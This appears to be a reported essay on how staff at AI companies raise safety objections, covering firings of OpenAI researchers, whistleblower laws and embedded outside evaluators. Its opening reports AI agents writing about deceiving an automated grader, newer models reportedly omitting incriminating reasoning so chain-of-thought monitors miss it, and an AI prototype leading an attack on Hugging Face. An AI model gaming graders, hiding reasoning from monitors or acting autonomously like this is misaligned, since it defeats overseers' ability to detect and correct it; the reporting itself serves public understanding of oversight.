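If the second claim is true, it weakens the main safeguard that OpenAI introduced after July. Reading the models' chains of thought would have worked well in that incident because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. According to OpenAI, they even wrote explicitly about trying to deceive the automated grader. A chain-of-thought monitor is much less useful if a newer model leaves out the incriminating part. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and Axios did not publish the tests behind it, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens.

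The employees disagreed about what to do:

- Some thought that researchers could solve the control problem, although nobody had yet done so for the most advanced models.
- Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.
- People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and stop releasing them to the public.

Keeping the models inside the companies would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it would do little about models that act on their own, since the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never available to the public. Anthropic made a similar point when it replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some supporters of the idea would offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics, without giving them the whole model.

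Stopping training would address the risk more directly, and would therefore mean giving up far more. The people who wanted to stop and those who thought the problem fixable seem to have agreed that no one could yet reliably control the most advanced models. They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Those who would continue training are relying on researchers to find a solution before a model does serious harm, while those who would stop want the solution first. Tests of current models can't settle this, because the disagreement is about models that nobody has trained yet.

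### How the companies answered

In reply to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety rules that might delay its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned over the company's approach to safety. OpenAI responded that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

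In public, the companies' leaders sounded much like their worried staff. Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Employees complained that executives would not act on such statements. Some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

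IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the Axios report included no response from executives to the charge about profits. OpenAI's training pauses, its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay are some evidence against the charge, since the companies accepted a cost each time. But withholding a whole generation of models would cost much more. Anthropic had also recently gone public, which gave it new shareholders with an interest in its growth. In premarket trading on the day of the report, its shares fell below their offering price for the first time, though nobody has shown that the report was the reason.

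The report led some Democratic members of Congress to call for more oversight. Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until the following year. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm. Testimony under oath would also let others question their claims, but the employees would lose the anonymity that had allowed them to speak.

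## How AI company staff can object, and what protects them

An employee who thinks an AI company is making a mistake can say so in a team meeting, without anyone outside the team having to know. The employee can escalate by filing a formal report, appealing to the board, signing an open letter, going to a regulator or the press, or resigning and explaining why. Each step tends to involve more people who could pressure the company, and to put the employee's job at greater risk.

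### Objecting inside the company

In the summer of 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, raised one objection through several of these steps. He feared that AI companies would build models that reason for longer without writing their reasoning down, which would leave monitors little to read. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, describes what he did. He first posted a link to Ryan Greenblatt's proposal against such designs in a Slack channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. By August Balesni and others had written their own version, which he says he discussed with a senior executive and a board member.

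His superiors did not dismiss the idea. Pachocki later warned publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and OpenAI's research leaders said that avoiding such a race would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But a company can agree with that and still wait for its competitors to commit first.

A formal report leaves a record, unlike a remark in a meeting. Reporters could later check the two OpenAI employees' warnings to executives about poor monitoring because the e-mails still existed.

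An appeal to the board bypasses managers, which many employees believe they must never do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company gave him a formal warning after he sent board members a memo about weak security, and mentioned the memo when it fired him in April 2024. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the reported reason was that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, had allegedly leaked information.

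### Open letters and complaints to regulators

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks from AI were not yet illegal. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to go public without punishment if those routes failed.

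The letter followed a dispute about OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. This discouraged people from speaking once they no longer had a manager to fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. When Vox reported the terms that May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

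That July, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements could deter staff from reporting to the government. The commission had clear rules on such agreements, but it would have been much less suited to handling doubts about whether a model was safe.

A far larger group of AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, described it as a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes her figure of 1,386 signatories, including herself, and her guess that they made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies.

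Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and it shows other doubters that they are not alone, which made a large difference in Asch's experiments. But a group that large can usually agree only on general demands. The petition's signers asked for a slower pace across the industry, and a manager could have sympathised with all of it and still approved the next release.

### Resignation: exit and voice

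In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation *exit* and trying to change it from inside *voice*. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have a reason to listen to someone they don't want to lose, but the person loses that leverage by leaving. Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes those who would have argued hardest for change.

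David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The Indian Express reports that he criticised *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear, and wanted safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. Mint quotes him on two changes he considered urgent. He wanted companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and he wanted researchers to learn how to ensure that models make safe choices even when unobserved, before anyone builds much more capable models.

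Robinson also blamed past success for making OpenAI less careful. He wrote that the moment called for humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". This is an insider's judgement of the company's culture in general, so it is weaker evidence than a record of one cancelled test would be. OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

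Robinson made an internal argument public by resigning, and he no longer had to protect his position. He also gave up his part in the next launch, and someone else will oversee its safety report.

Earlier departures from OpenAI show how many potential objectors a company can lose this way. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led its research on controlling future AI systems, both resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other groups. Kokotajlo estimated that summer that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He described those who left as "individually giving up". If the most worried people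 leave, a survey of those who remain will show less worry, even if the models are no safer.

Resigning can still have more effect than years of objecting as an employee. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days Amodei and Altman had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Coxon's timing helped, because METR had just published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in and many of his peers had already signed the petition.

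Staying does not guarantee influence either. Hirschman described officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The experiments on devil's advocates suggest a similar danger.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report confused, but within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned several people, including Balesni, Wang and their colleague Tomek Korbak, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. A week later OpenAI fired the three at simultaneous meetings. It confirmed the dismissals on October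 1.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. They describe what they heard as follows:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI told him that he had dealt with an outside party through unapproved channels. He had exchanged messages with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation, on Signal as well as on OpenAI's own Slack.
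- Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. By her account she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

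OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that all three dismissed researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints the statement, which does not identify the breach.

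Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but some of the evidence favors OpenAI. Korbak had posted on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so, and Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. OpenAI did not fire either of them at the time. It was also looking for the source of a real leak, and some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear, so investigators could not read everything they had sent.

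Disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, but an OpenAI spokeswoman said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail, so it is unclear what the complaint against Wang was. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. As with the four doctors at the Karolinska Institute, an inquiry into how the objectors handled information drew attention away from their objections.

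OpenAI could have reduced the damage without publishing any secrets. The researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee on October 8, and its members could examine the evidence and say whether it supported the dismissals. OpenAI's staff do not know which conduct to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. A cautious employee who knows only that three people lost their jobs after working with outsiders will probably avoid outsiders, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

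### Company policies and laws

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on January 12, eleven days after California's law on advanced AI (SB 53) took effect. The table compares the policy with Anthropic's similar promise, two laws and a bill.

| | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI employees | Concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy | Managers, the personnel, compliance or legal teams, an anonymous hotline, or government agencies | OpenAI forbids retaliation, but its summary names no independent body to enforce the ban |
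| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | Anthropic staff | Possible breaches of that policy | The officer in charge of the policy, anonymously | Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms to block safety concerns |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate | A lawsuit, in which a court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's lawyers |
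| The EU's AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | National courts can award compensation, and the employer must show that it had another reason for what it did |
| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, federal agencies or Congress | A complaint to the Department of Labor, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |

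Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who speak up, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate policy on raising AI safety concerns.

At OpenAI, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some matters reach the board's audit committee. Security staff also carried out the investigation that ended in the three dismissals. They may not have been the same people who handle reports, but the security team's involvement in both might still worry an employee deciding whether to use the hotline.

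California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. The EU's AI Office opened its own anonymous channel in November 2025, and the European Commission said legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act would begin on August 2, 2026. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan US bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but it does not appear to have become law.

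SB 53 protects disclosures only to listed recipients, and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. Korbak and Balesni therefore could not rely on it to protect their conversations with METR or Greenblatt, even if they revealed no secrets. Their internal warnings might be protected. If they showed that a protected warning had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

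### An engineer with incomplete evidence

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California is testing whether a new model will help someone make a dangerous virus. The model gives a worrying answer in 2 of her first 40 attempts. Her team had planned 400 attempts, but the model has done so well on other tests that managers bring the release forward and tell her to stop. No law requires the company to run the other 360 attempts, and it has not promised to run them.

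Her results suggest a rate of 5%, but at a 95% confidence level the true rate could be from 0.6% to 17%. If she had finished the test and found 20 worrying answers in 400, the range would have been about 3% to 8%.

Under a policy like OpenAI's, an employee can report her doubts without claiming that anyone has broken a rule. The company would break its own policy if it punished her, but she would have to rely on the company to enforce it.

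SB 53 would probably cover the engineer because her job is to assess such risks. A colleague who works on making the model faster and sees the same results might not be protected. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. This is a much lighter burden than Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch, since she wouldn't have to prove that the model is unsafe. But the company's lawyers could argue that 2 answers out of 40 don't show a substantial danger, and her managers cancelled the test that might have given her the evidence to rebut them.

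She would be in a stronger position if the company had promised the full test in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so stopping at 40 attempts would be a breach she could report even if the actual danger was small. If a company's framework is vague, its staff have fewer breaches to report.

The EU rules give more protection in some ways. They cover someone who had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach but turned out to be wrong, and she might reasonably suspect that the company had not assessed the model's risks as thoroughly as the AI Act requires. But a European court would struggle to make a California employer give her job back. The federal bill would suit her case best, because it covers serious dangers even when no law has been broken. But its test of a substantial and specific danger would raise the same problem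 as SB 53's.

If she took her results to a newspaper, SB 53 would not protect her, and she would probably be breaking her confidentiality agreement. Telling her managers is the safest option, but they have already decided to go ahead.

### Protection does not stop a release

If the company fires the engineer and she wins her case, she may get compensation or even her job back. By then the public may have been using the model for a year. SB 53 gives her no power to delay the release while somebody examines her report, and OpenAI mentions no such power in its policy summary.

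A company could give its staff limited power to stop a release by requiring a written answer to any formal safety objection before the release goes ahead. It could limit the delay to, say, three days so that one person can't block a launch indefinitely. In the engineer's case, three days might be enough to run the other 360 attempts.

Governments have more power, but they tend to use it late. The AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge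 to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. A ruling for the state could change how OpenAI tests its models, but only long after the decisions that staff had warned about.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since offered quite different terms. If evaluators independently found the problem that worried an employee, the company could not treat it as one person's opinion.

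| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Employees should share information, apart from a few categories | OpenAI approves staff in advance; if anyone else approaches, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models | Information that is technically hard to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
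| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, says that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks, still needs approval to publish.

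OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to an audit.

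These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Balesni says that in his last week there he was already asking colleagues why they were still negotiating over access Altman had promised.

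The engineer with 40 test results could not discuss her doubts with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI had approved her in advance, so without that approval she would gain little from Apollo's presence. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what she told it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. METR proposed a better arrangement in October, when it asked AI companies to allow private interviews with staff.

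Time also limited the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in. They had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong or missing key details.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that its evaluators can stop a release. The evaluators apparently only advise, as data monitoring committees do in medicine. An AI company can receive an unfavorable report and launch anyway, and the public will learn of the disagreement only if the evaluators are free to publish it in time.

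### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some secrets, even from people with good intentions. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. OpenAI similarly cites national security as a reason to keep its ban on revealing trade secrets, though it exempts disclosures that the law protects. If a method for building a more powerful model leaks, the leak can't be undone, and less careful developers can copy the method.

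The article about Astra illustrates the danger of leaks. If a technique makes models more capable and harder to monitor, publicity about it could start the race that Pachocki and Balesni feared. Leaks can also discourage dissent inside a company, because people argue less freely on Slack when they think a colleague may pass on what they write.

However, evaluators may need to know how a model is designed. Balesni objected to designs that would hide a model's reasoning, and both companies can withhold their designs from outsiders. Anthropic does not share model architecture with METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Evaluators can still test how a finished model behaves, but they may not learn that a company is planning a less transparent model early enough to object easily.

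Companies could let a few evaluators examine the design on company computers. The evaluators would have to keep the details secret, but they would have the right to publish their conclusion about whether anyone can still monitor the model. The details could leak, but a company already takes that risk with every engineer who works on the design. Companies would also need the clear written rules that Korbak wants on what staff can tell evaluators and through which channels. OpenAI could then discipline someone who broke the rules, and colleagues would know what that person had done wrong.
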